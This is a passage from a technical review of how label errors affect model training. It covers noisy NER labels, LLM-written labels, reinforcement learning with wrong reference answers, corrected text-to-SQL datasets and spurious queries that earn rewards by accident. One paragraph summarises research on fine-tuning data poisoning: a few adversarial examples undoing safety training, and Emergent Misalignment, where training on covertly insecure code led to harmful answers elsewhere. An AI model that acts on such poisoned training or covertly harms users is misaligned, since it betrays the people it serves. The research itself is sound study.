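They checked which pattern natural disagreements follow by having a language model from a different family relabel the 1,065 test examples. It disagreed with the recorded label on 37. In 33 of these, it had to choose among named options. It chose the confusable one 16 times, or 11 times under a stricter way of identifying that option. Chance would give about nine. Natural disagreements therefore seem to fall between the two artificial patterns, but the sample is small and no person labelled any of the data.

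### Errors that annotators really make

The best evidence on human mistakes comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, organisation and location. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, took news articles whose labels Rücker and Akbik had corrected in 2023, and collected six faulty versions of the same labels:

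- the original expert annotations
- the majority vote of crowd workers
- a best-case crowd version, which uses the correct label whenever any worker gave it
- matches with a knowledge base and lists of names
- the combined output of simple rules and other models
- labels from the language model GPT-3.5

They fine-tuned the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, on each version and tested it on corrected labels.

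For comparison, they also corrupted the correct labels in two ways. One spread errors evenly over the types. The other turned each type into each other type as often as the real errors did (the same noise matrix), but on randomly chosen words. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model finds. The noise rate is 100 minus the F1 of the faulty labels themselves.

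| Source of the labels | Noise rate (%) | Real errors | Same noise matrix, random words | Evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 0 | 94.0 | – | – |
| Experts | 5.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd, best case | 15.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Knowledge base | 31.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
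| GPT-3.5 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Real errors did more harm than evenly spread ones at every rate, by 17 points on average. At high rates, most of this difference comes from which types the annotators confuse, because artificial errors with the same matrix did almost as much damage. In the labels from rules and other models, they did slightly more. (The artificial versions have slightly different noise rates, up to eight points higher in one case, so the comparison is not exact.)

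The experts' errors lowered the score by 4.2 points, while both kinds of artificial noise at a similar rate were almost harmless. Three quarters of the experts' errors were names with the wrong type. The model trained on the experts' labels found only 82% of the organisations in the test set and labelled some organisations as locations. The model trained on corrected labels found 95% and did not mislabel them in this way. A city's name can also stand for its football team, so an annotator could easily make this mistake repeatedly. The mistake resembles WikiSQL's confusion between a number of rows and a quantity in a cell, since both follow something that a model can recognise.

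The models also fitted real errors from the start of training, without the early phase in which networks usually fit mostly the correct labels. Pretraining did not prevent this. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a pretrained network with one that started from random weights, and both fitted the crowd workers' errors early.

Discarding the mislabelled examples helped little with the experts' errors, though it would probably have solved the problem for Laya. Training only on the sentences that the experts had labelled correctly, about 93% of the total, raised the score from 89.8 to 90.3, still well below 94.0. This is probably because experts make mistakes on difficult names, so removing the mislabelled sentences also removes the examples from which a model could learn to handle those names.

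Expert errors lowered the scores of more than one model. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained two models on the same expert labels. The smaller one, DistilBERT, lost 4.0 points and XLM-RoBERTa-large lost 4.6.

### When another model writes the labels

Developers increasingly use a large language model to label data and then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model on the result. The 2026 study tested this on four datasets of names, using XLM-RoBERTa-large as the smaller model. One dataset is the news articles from *NoiseBench*. BC5CDR contains diseases and chemicals, OntoNotes has 18 types of name, and Wikigold comes from Wikipedia. These are the F1 scores on test sets with human labels:

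| Dataset | Large model answering directly | Small model trained on its labels | Small model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| News articles | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small model scored within about three points of the large model that had labelled its data, and 9 to 17 points below what it could have reached with human labels. If the large model's mistakes had been random, the small model should have done clearly better than the large one, because the correct labels would have outweighed the wrong ones. It did not, which suggests that the mistakes follow patterns.

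Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that when the small model missed a name, the large one had missed it too in 79% of cases. The overlap was 81% for names with the wrong boundaries but only 55% for names with the wrong type. Some of this overlap would occur even without copying, because both models probably find the same names hard. Comparing the results with those of a model trained on human labels would show how much, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

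### Deliberately wrong answers

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) report that larger models can be more vulnerable to consistent errors. They fine-tuned small language models (270 million to 4 billion parameters) on 11,265 general instructions and answers. In some runs they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers with answers to other questions. In others they used answers written by a language model to contradict the instruction while keeping its format, such as a list of the three smallest countries when the question asked for the three largest.

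The models rarely gave irrelevant answers until most of the training answers were irrelevant, but many of them learned the contradictory pattern when only a quarter of the answers followed it. Within a family, the larger models learned the pattern more readily, and Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model before fine-tuning, was among those that lost the most accuracy. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain this, since larger models make fewer of them. These results are weak evidence about normal datasets, however, because the errors were deliberate and never made up less than 25% of the data.

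Deliberately bad training data can also change a model's behaviour outside the task. Li and Sen cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that as few as ten adversarial examples can undo a model's safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so it depended on the intent the examples suggested. Accidental label errors do not suggest bad intent, so there is reason to expect less of this harm from them. But the studies of random and natural errors above tested each model only on the task it was trained for, so they could not have detected wider changes.

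## Does reinforcement learning tolerate wrong reference answers?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains directly on the recorded answer, even if it is wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on its own answers, and the recorded answer, called the reference, only determines which of them earn a reward. A wrong reference can therefore mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. This makes RLVR tolerant of some errors, and in 2025 one group reported large gains from training on wrong references alone. In later experiments, however, a model trained with wrong references for mathematics problems scored 8 to 10 points below one trained with correct references, and training on uncorrected text-to-SQL data left a strong model worse than before.

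### How a reference becomes a reward

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
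4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, which limits how far one step can move the model.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question. Eight are right, four are the same wrong answer, X, and four are other wrong answers. The advantages depend on the reference:

| Reference | Right answers | Answer X | Other answers |
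|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| X | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| A wrong answer that nobody gave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference is a wrong answer X, training moves the model towards X, even though the model already got the question right half the time. If no answer in the group matches the reference, every reward equals the average, so the model does not change and the question only wastes computing time.

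### Active and inactive wrong references

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. A wrong answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of 16 sampled answers, and one it gives 10% of the time appears in about 81%. A reference can also become active during training as the model's answers change.

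To compare the two kinds, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 800 mathematics problems. To create inactive errors, they replaced some reference answers with strings the model was very unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers the model had just given. They also tested a method that corrects references during training. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

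| Wrong references | Inactive | Inactive, with correction | Active | Active, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When only 80 of the 800 references were right, the model still gained 11 points if the errors were inactive, but ended up worse than before training if they were active. At error rates between 30% and 70%, mathematics scores for the two kinds of error differ by less than two points. The gap is wider on three benchmarks of science and general reasoning, where at a 50% error rate the model averaged 57.2% with inactive errors and 49.1% with active ones. Some of the figures are irregular (the corrected score for active errors is higher at 50% than at 30%), so differences of a few points may be chance.

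The correction method, Online Label Refinement, uses the model's own answers. For each problem, it records the most common answer in the group and the share of the group that gave it. After the first few passes through the data, it replaces the reference with that answer if its share has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over training so far. In the run with 50% active errors, more than 90% of the answers it selected were right.

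This works because training on problems with right references also improves the model's answers to other problems. Early in training, the most common answer became more accurate at about the same pace on problems with right and wrong references. Accuracy on the two groups diverged only later, much as in the image experiments. But the method needs a model that tends towards the right answer. Where the model keeps making the same mistake, that mistake becomes the new reference. At 90% active errors, the corrected run ended at 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model.

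### Gains from answers that are all wrong

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. They then measured how far its accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| For matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| For matching a wrong answer the model had given | 24.1 |
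| At random | 21.4 |
| For putting the final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must come from something other than the references. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the clipping in GRPO, which can amplify behaviors learned in pretraining even when the reward is uninformative. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

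Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also argues for contamination. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suspect the low score before training, which makes any gain look larger. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting alone achieves.

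Gupta and Joshi consider the explanation unsettled. They note that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same training. Whatever the explanation, a model's improvement over its starting score is weak evidence of how much the references matter. Comparing right and wrong references in otherwise identical training is a better test.

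### Removing the right answers from the wrong ones

By that comparison, Shao and colleagues' wrong references lowered performance by only 5 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, suspected that some of these references were not wrong. They checked 20 at random and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

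Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and compared these with the supposedly wrong references, using software and a second model as judge. They excluded 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100. A mistaken answer from GPT-5 Pro can only cause them to drop a reference that was indeed wrong, so the check errs toward removing too much.

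They trained the same model on the remaining wrong references. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on right references, 10.0 points lower on the AIME contest and 8.5 points lower on the AMC contest. It also did slightly worse than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. The gap on MATH-500 is now 9 points instead of 5, although part of the increase may come from differences between the two groups' training runs.

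The wrong references came from the model itself, so it already tended to make these mistakes and had little to learn. During training, it received 149% more reward on average from them than another copy received from correct references. The trained model still beat its untrained version when each had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems, by up to 6.1 points.

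Random references did far more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than its untrained version. This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, because a random number should usually be inactive. One likely reason is that small whole numbers are common answers, so a few will match by luck. A single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and the model can learn only from these accidental matches. In the inactive experiment, the strings almost never matched, and at least a tenth of the references were right.

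Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO at a 50% error rate, and none solved the problem. Other researchers had designed these variants to make training more stable or less biased. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct references. One variant, PGFC, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even when given the true rate. It assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, whereas each wrong reference here was a mistake the model was prone to make on that question.

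### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies found more tolerance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code, using unit tests instead of reference answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs.

| Study | Model and task | Error | Training problems | Result |
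|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, code | rewards of a whole group reversed at random | 374 | about 2 points lost at 30%, much more from 40% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | the model's own wrong answers | 12,769 | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, mathematics and science | the model's most common wrong answer | 2,048 | gains hold up to 70% |
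| Rahman and colleagues | Llama, mathematics and science; Qwen, graph puzzles | the same | 2,048 (fewer for graph puzzles) | clearly worse from 50% |

Differences in the kind of error explain much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a reward that was wrong on one pass was usually right on the next. Reversing all the rewards in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at 30% it keeps the correct sign and 40% of its size. A wrong reference answer produces the same error on every pass, so the errors don't average out.

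Even random errors do more harm when they affect individual answers than when they affect whole groups. In the same experiments, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while reversing them for 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 89.1. Most of the other comparisons between error types are based on one or two runs, and Plesner and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals include larger losses than the averages.

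Tolerance for errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much error RLVR can tolerate.

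Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Their Llama model reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 training steps on eight mathematics problems, while two Qwen models took 170 and 302. More often than the Qwen models, it also gave correct answers that its written reasoning did not support, which suggests that it was memorising answers. With 2,048 problems, its reward rose almost equally fast however many reference answers were wrong.

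Further training made Llama3.2-3B more tolerant of wrong reference answers. After training on 52 billion more tokens (words and word pieces) of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, the model improved clearly under reinforcement learning even with 70% of the references wrong. Training on worked reasoning without the extra mathematical text was not enough at that error rate. Within one domain, tolerance seems to depend on prior training rather than on anything particular to Qwen or Llama.

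The effect of the number of training problems is harder to separate from the effect of the model. The smaller Qwen models learned about as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048, so with 70% of the references wrong they still had far more right ones than they needed. Llama needed at least 512 problems to learn much. At a 50% error rate it had about 1,024 right references but still did worse than with clean data, so the wrong references must have done harm beyond replacing right ones.

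Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The model could therefore already solve every training problem some of the time, and training mainly had to make it more reliable. This may be why wrong references did so little harm there. Errors should matter more in text-to-SQL, where the model has to learn new rules from the references, such as how annotators chose to treat ties, duplicates and missing values.

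### The same 600 questions, original and corrected

Zhu and Kang checked 600 random examples from BIRD's training set by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%), with one researcher proposing each correction and another reviewing it. They then trained five language models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. A query earned a reward of 1 if it returned the same result as the gold query.

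The test set was BIRD Mini-Dev with corrections by the company Arcwise, which had changed 161 of its 498 questions. All five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples. PGFC did not reliably close the gap. Models trained with it on the original examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected ones.

This is better evidence about ordinary datasets than the mathematics experiments, because the errors are annotators' real mistakes at their natural rate. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect went in the same direction in five models. The corrected training set was slightly smaller, at 588 examples, presumably because Zhu and Kang dropped 12 questions that nobody could answer from the database. That would be too few to explain the gap.

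The gap does not reveal whether the corrected examples helped or the original ones did harm. That takes a comparison with the untrained model.

### A small verified set against a large unverified one

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes ReViSQL, a training recipe from a group that includes Zhu and Kang. SQL experts checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and corrected errors in 61% of them. The group then compared training Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight language model, on these verified examples with training it on the original set, which is 3.8 times as large.

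They tested on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. One has corrected queries only, and the other has corrected questions and background knowledge as well. The scores below, in per cent, are worked out from the final system's accuracy and the published differences:

| Training of Kimi-K2.6 | Corrected queries only | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Original BIRD examples, adjusted reward | 74.4 | 80.0 |
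| Verified examples, plain reward | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Verified examples, adjusted reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |

The verified examples raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points, while the larger unverified set lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0. Training could plausibly hurt this model because it already answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly, whereas the experts found errors in 52% of the gold queries they sampled from the training set. A correct query earned no reward if its result differed from that of a faulty gold query.

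One model's errors with DISTINCT support this explanation. A BIRD question asks how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. The original gold query joins tweets to users and counts the rows without DISTINCT, so it counts a man once for every matching tweet he posted. It also wrongly sets the threshold at 10 likes. On 30 test problems that need DISTINCT, a model trained on uncorrected data used it properly in only five. A model may also forget DISTINCT without seeing any bad examples, so the untrained model's count on the same problems would show how much of this came from training.

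The published comparison of +7.2 with −7.0 is slightly uneven, because only the run on unverified data used the adjusted reward. That reward gives less credit to a query that returns the right result but is not equivalent to the gold query. If the gold query is faulty, this can penalise a correct query that returns the same result. But the adjustment cannot explain the whole difference. The group also trained Qwen3-235B with the plain reward on both sets, and training on the verified examples still gave scores 16.1 points higher on the test with corrected queries and 11.0 points higher on the fully corrected test.

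The group kept the version of each model that scored best on held-out examples, which may also have put the unverified run at a disadvantage. If those examples came from the same source as the training data, the ones for the unverified run had faulty gold queries, and the group may not have kept that run's best version.

### What else could explain the gain?

The verified examples are more accurate than the originals, and they also share conventions with the corrected test sets. The same group corrected the 2,500 training examples and produced the two test versions, which extend Arcwise's corrections. Its checklist for training queries covers ties, duplicates, missing values and which columns to return. For example, when a question asks for the movies with the most ratings, the corrected query returns every movie tied for first, while the original returned only one.

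Most of these rules are sensible, but a model that has learned them has an advantage on a test that the same people corrected. It may gain points for knowing their preferences, as a model trained on faulty labels gains points for knowing the annotators' mistakes. The 600-question experiment is less exposed to this problem because an outside company corrected the test, though two of the researchers reviewed the corrections and judged them sound.

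Spider 2.0 is a stricter check because other people wrote its questions and gold queries, and the group did not correct them. On 135 of its questions that use SQLite, the database system behind BIRD, Qwen3-235B scored 37.0% after training on verified examples, 11.8 points (16 correct answers) more than after training on the original ones. On Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions and requires a different dialect of SQL, the lead was 14.0 points. These gains are about as large as the gain on the corrected BIRD questions, which suggests that shared conventions don't explain most of it.

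This evidence is weaker because the benchmarks overlap (Spider 2.0-Snow includes rewritten versions of the SQLite questions) and because Spider 2.0-Snow has many label errors of its own. However, errors that resemble BIRD's should favour the model trained on the original examples, so they are unlikely to have created the lead.

Spider 2.0 does not settle whether the verified examples helped because they were correct or because they were harder. Correcting a query usually made it more complex:

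| Average per query | Original BIRD training set | Verified examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 2.08 | 2.36 |
| Functions | 1.67 | 2.10 |
| Aggregations | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Subqueries (queries inside a query) | 0.088 | 0.26 |

A model rewarded for matching more complex queries gets more practice at writing them. Gold queries in Spider 2.0 are about five times as long as BIRD's, so this practice could help even more there than on BIRD. This effect is hard to separate from that of correcting the queries, since corrections often make them more complex. For example, a query needs a subquery to return every tied movie but not to return just one.

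The examples that the experts left unchanged, about 39% of those they checked, could be used to test this. The experts found no fault in them, and nobody made them harder. Training one model on these and another on the same number of random examples from the original set would show the effect of removing errors without rewriting any queries. Matching the two sets for complexity would make the test fairer, because simple queries are probably more likely to have been correct originally.

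## Can a parser be trained from answers alone, without annotated queries?

RLVR rewards a model when its query returns the recorded result, however the query is written. Semantic parsing researchers relied on this kind of evidence well before RLVR. A fully supervised parser trains on questions paired with gold queries, while a weakly supervised parser gets only questions and answers and has to search for a query that returns each answer. Weak supervision originally appealed to researchers because the data cost less to collect, since people can answer a question about a table without knowing SQL.

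On WikiSQL, the best parsers trained from answers alone (weak supervision) came within three points of the same parsers trained on gold queries. Weak supervision also prevents some wrong gold queries from harming the parser, but it introduces a new error, the spurious query, which returns the right answer by accident.

### Right by accident

Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, give the example of a medal table that includes these nations:

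| Nation | Silver | Gold | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| GBR | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| CHN | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| RUS | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The question is which nation won the most silver medals, and the answer is USA. Three different queries return it, but only one still works if China's silver medals rise from 11 to 13:

| Query | Result | Result if China had 13 silver medals |
|---|---|---|
| Nation with the most silver | USA | CHN |
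| Nation with the most gold | USA | USA |
| Nation with the lowest rank number | USA | USA |

A parser that settles on the third query may learn to return the top-ranked row whenever a question contains "the most", which fails on any table ranked by something else.

Many questions have wrong queries that happen to return the right answer. In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) listed simple queries for each WikiSQL question and kept those that returned the recorded answer. The median question had five such queries, and the average was 346 because a few questions had a very large number. Answers that are small numbers are especially uninformative. If the answer is 5, a COUNT over any five cells returns it.

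Agarwal and colleagues measured the harm in a simpler task, in which an agent follows written directions through a maze. Agents trained only on the intended routes reached the goal in 92.6% of new mazes. When the training data also included routes that reached the goal while ignoring the directions, the figure fell to 69.8%. Both groups had solved nearly all the training mazes, so the problem did not show in their training scores.

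### Learning from answers on WikiSQL

Zhong and colleagues made limited use of query results when they released WikiSQL. Their parser learned the column and the operator from gold queries, but it also learned the conditions from rewards of +1 for the right result, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for an invalid query. The rewards raised execution accuracy from 57.1% to 59.4%.

Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) trained a parser without gold queries in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored below 10%, because an untrained parser almost never produces a successful query to learn from. They searched systematically, never trying the same query twice, and stored every successful query in a memory. Training used both the stored queries and new attempts, weighting each stored query by the probability the parser gave it,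 so that implausible ones counted for little. The stored queries together always kept a minimum weight, so training still used them when the parser was weak. Their parser scored 72.6%.

Agarwal and colleagues added a wider search and a learned reward, which ranks the successful queries by features such as their length and how many items they share with the question. They adjusted the ranking so that a parser trained with it did better on held-out questions. Together, these additions raised the average score over five runs from 72.4% to 74.8%, and the wider search accounted for 1.8 of the 2.4 points.

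Min and colleagues changed how the parser learns when several candidate queries return the right answer. The usual method, maximum marginal likelihood, raises the total probability of all those queries. If a parser gives the three medal queries probabilities of 20%, 10% and 10%, this method raises all three, with half the weight on the first and a quarter on each of the others. Any split that adds up to 100% scores equally well. Min and colleagues instead used hard expectation-maximisation, which picks the most probable candidate, trains on it as if it were the gold query, and picks again at the next step.

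A parser can be trained from answers alone if, among the candidate queries that return the right answer, the most probable one is usually correct. This is plausible because the correct query follows the wording of the question on every table, while most spurious queries return the right answer only because of the contents of a single table. The spurious queries then resemble scattered label errors, which the correct labels outweigh. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) uses a similar idea to discard candidates whose execution results differ from those of the majority.

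*TAPAS* (2020) describes a model that writes no query at all. It selects cells of the table and, if needed, an operator to apply to them. The table compares each system's execution accuracy on WikiSQL's test set with a fully supervised score from the same period:

| System | Trained on answers (%) | Trained on queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2018 | 72.6 | 78.5 (the best system they list) |
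| Agarwal and colleagues, 2019 | 74.8 | 86.2 (SQLova) |
| Min and colleagues, 2019 | 83.9 | 86.2 (SQLova, the same parser) |
| *TAPAS*, 2020 | 83.6 | 86.4 (the same model, given the gold cells and operators) |

The last two rows are the fairest comparisons, and in them the parsers trained without queries score 2.3 and 2.8 points lower than those trained with them. The jump in 2019 did not come from a better parser, since SQLova scored only 70.5% when Min and colleagues trained it with maximum marginal likelihood. However, their method depends on listing the candidate queries in advance, which is possible because WikiSQL's queries are short. Nobody could list every candidate for a BIRD question that needs several tables and a nested query.

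### What the answers leave out

A parser can return the right answer from a wrong query. On the development set, Min and colleagues' parser returned the recorded answer to 7,110 of 8,421 questions, but its query was identical to the gold query for only 6,296 of those. The other 814 are a mix of equally good queries, spurious queries and wrong gold queries. Min and colleagues give examples but no counts.

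Weak supervision helped in one example, where the question asks for the episode with a certain production code and the gold query needlessly takes the minimum of the episode number. Training on answers gave no reason to include the MIN, and the parser left it out. Another question asks for the battleship in a battle on May 13, 1915. Here weak supervision did harm, because the parser searched by date alone and didn't check that the ship was a battleship.

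The operator is the hardest part of a WikiSQL query to infer from the answer. According to *TAPAS*, 17% of development questions have a SUM, AVG or COUNT in the gold query, but in more than 98% of these the operator applies to one cell or none. The answer therefore rarely shows whether the query needs a SUM or AVG. Removing operators from the model lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points.

### A third of the rewards

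The problem returned with RLVR, where a query can also earn the full reward by accident. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, the ReViSQL group checked the queries that earned rewards while Kimi-K2.6 was training. They used VeriEQL, a program that tests whether two queries always return the same result. Over 300 training steps, it showed that between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the gold queries. The average was 32.8%, and the share did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the gold query averaged a customer's order totals and the model's query averaged the prices of individual items, but the results matched because each of that customer's orders contained one item.

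The steady rate makes sense, because a spurious query and a correct one earn the same reward. In *Reward Blindness*, Shang (2026) found the same in simulated training, where a reward based only on results did not correct errors that leave the output unchanged.

VeriEQL searches for a counterexample, a small database on which the two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with one query that selects rows with an id above 1 and another that selects rows with an id above 2. The checker represents a table of limited size with unknown values, encodes each query's result as formulas, and adds the condition that the results differ. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formulas and the condition. In this example, it finds a table with one row, whose id is 2, and only the first query returns that row. If no such counterexample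 exists, the queries are equivalent on all databases up to that size. The ReViSQL group allowed two rows per table and 30 seconds per check.

The 32.8% can overstate the share of wrong queries, because a refutation shows only that the model's query differs from the gold query, and the gold query may be the wrong one. Klopfenstein and colleagues applied a similar check to ten systems on BIRD, whose reported accuracy dropped by 11.3% to 14.2%, and found that the gold query was often at fault. For example, one question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, but a slip in the gold query's syntax means it excludes only one of the two normal values. None of the ten systems wrote an equivalent query. The figure can also be too low, since the checker cannot handle some queries and misses differences that need three rows to appear.

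Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) found a much lower rate in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, where they ran each query on altered copies of a synthetic shop database as well as the original. Only 5% to 8% of the queries that passed on the original failed on a copy. In one case, a model counted orders when the question asked for distinct customers. Both counts were 10 on the original, but they were 15 and 12 on a copy where two customers had placed several orders. The copies follow the shop's business rules, whereas VeriEQL can use any small database that fits the table structure, so VeriEQL probably refutes more queries that would work on realistic data. The two tests also used different models and questions.

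In Rai and colleagues' main runs, the share of accidental passes, where a wrong query returns the right answer, fell during training even under the ordinary reward. It rose on 36 hard questions, chosen because 89% of the starting model's passes on them were accidental. This fits the explanation for hard expectation-maximisation. Training can overcome spurious queries when correct ones are more common, but it reinforces them when the model produces few correct queries to reward.

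### A smaller reward instead of none

The ReViSQL group's remedy is to score a query 0 if its result is wrong, 0.8 if its result is right but VeriEQL finds a counterexample, and 1 if its result is right and VeriEQL finds none.

The group did not set this last reward to zero because VeriEQL can fail, for example by running out of time or meeting an operator it does not support. But queries on which the checker reaches no verdict already keep the full reward. The reduced reward therefore matters mainly when a refutation is misleading, because the gold query is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the counterexample could not occur in practice. (The checker treats every column as either whole numbers or text.)

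GRPO's formula shows what the 0.8 does. Suppose a model writes 16 queries for one question:

| Group | Reward if refuted | Not refuted | Refuted | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 not refuted, 4 refuted, 4 wrong | 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| the same | 0.8 | +0.73 | +0.24 | −1.70 |
| the same | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 not refuted, 4 refuted | 0.8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |

With a reward of 0.8, training still favours a refuted query over one with the wrong result, so a misleading refutation does limited harm. With a reward of 0, training would push both down equally hard. This protection fails when every query in the group returns the right result, as in the last row. The formula then magnifies the small difference in reward, and training pushes the refuted queries down as hard as if their reward were 0.

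The group's complete reward raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on the two corrected tests. This reward combines the checker with a penalty for models that do not work through the background knowledge step by step. The group did not test the two parts separately, so the checker's contribution is unknown.

Another remedy is to check each query on altered copies of the database. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) applied the same idea to images. It used a dataset that pairs each sentence with four images, and accepted a program only if it judged the sentence correctly for all four. This cut the chance of a wrong program passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. Rai and colleagues use hidden copies of databases in the same way. In a test on deliberately faulty queries, the copies cut the share that earned the full reward from 29.5% to 16.8%, without rejecting any of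 2,847 correct queries.

However, the better check did not produce a better parser. Over three training runs, the model trained with the copies answered 8.4% of test questions correctly, against 11.7% with the ordinary reward. On Spider, it did better by 1.6 points. Both differences changed sign in one of the three runs, so they may be chance. The two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of the model's queries, so the copies added little to learn from. The model also had only 3.35 billion parameters, and a larger one might learn differently.

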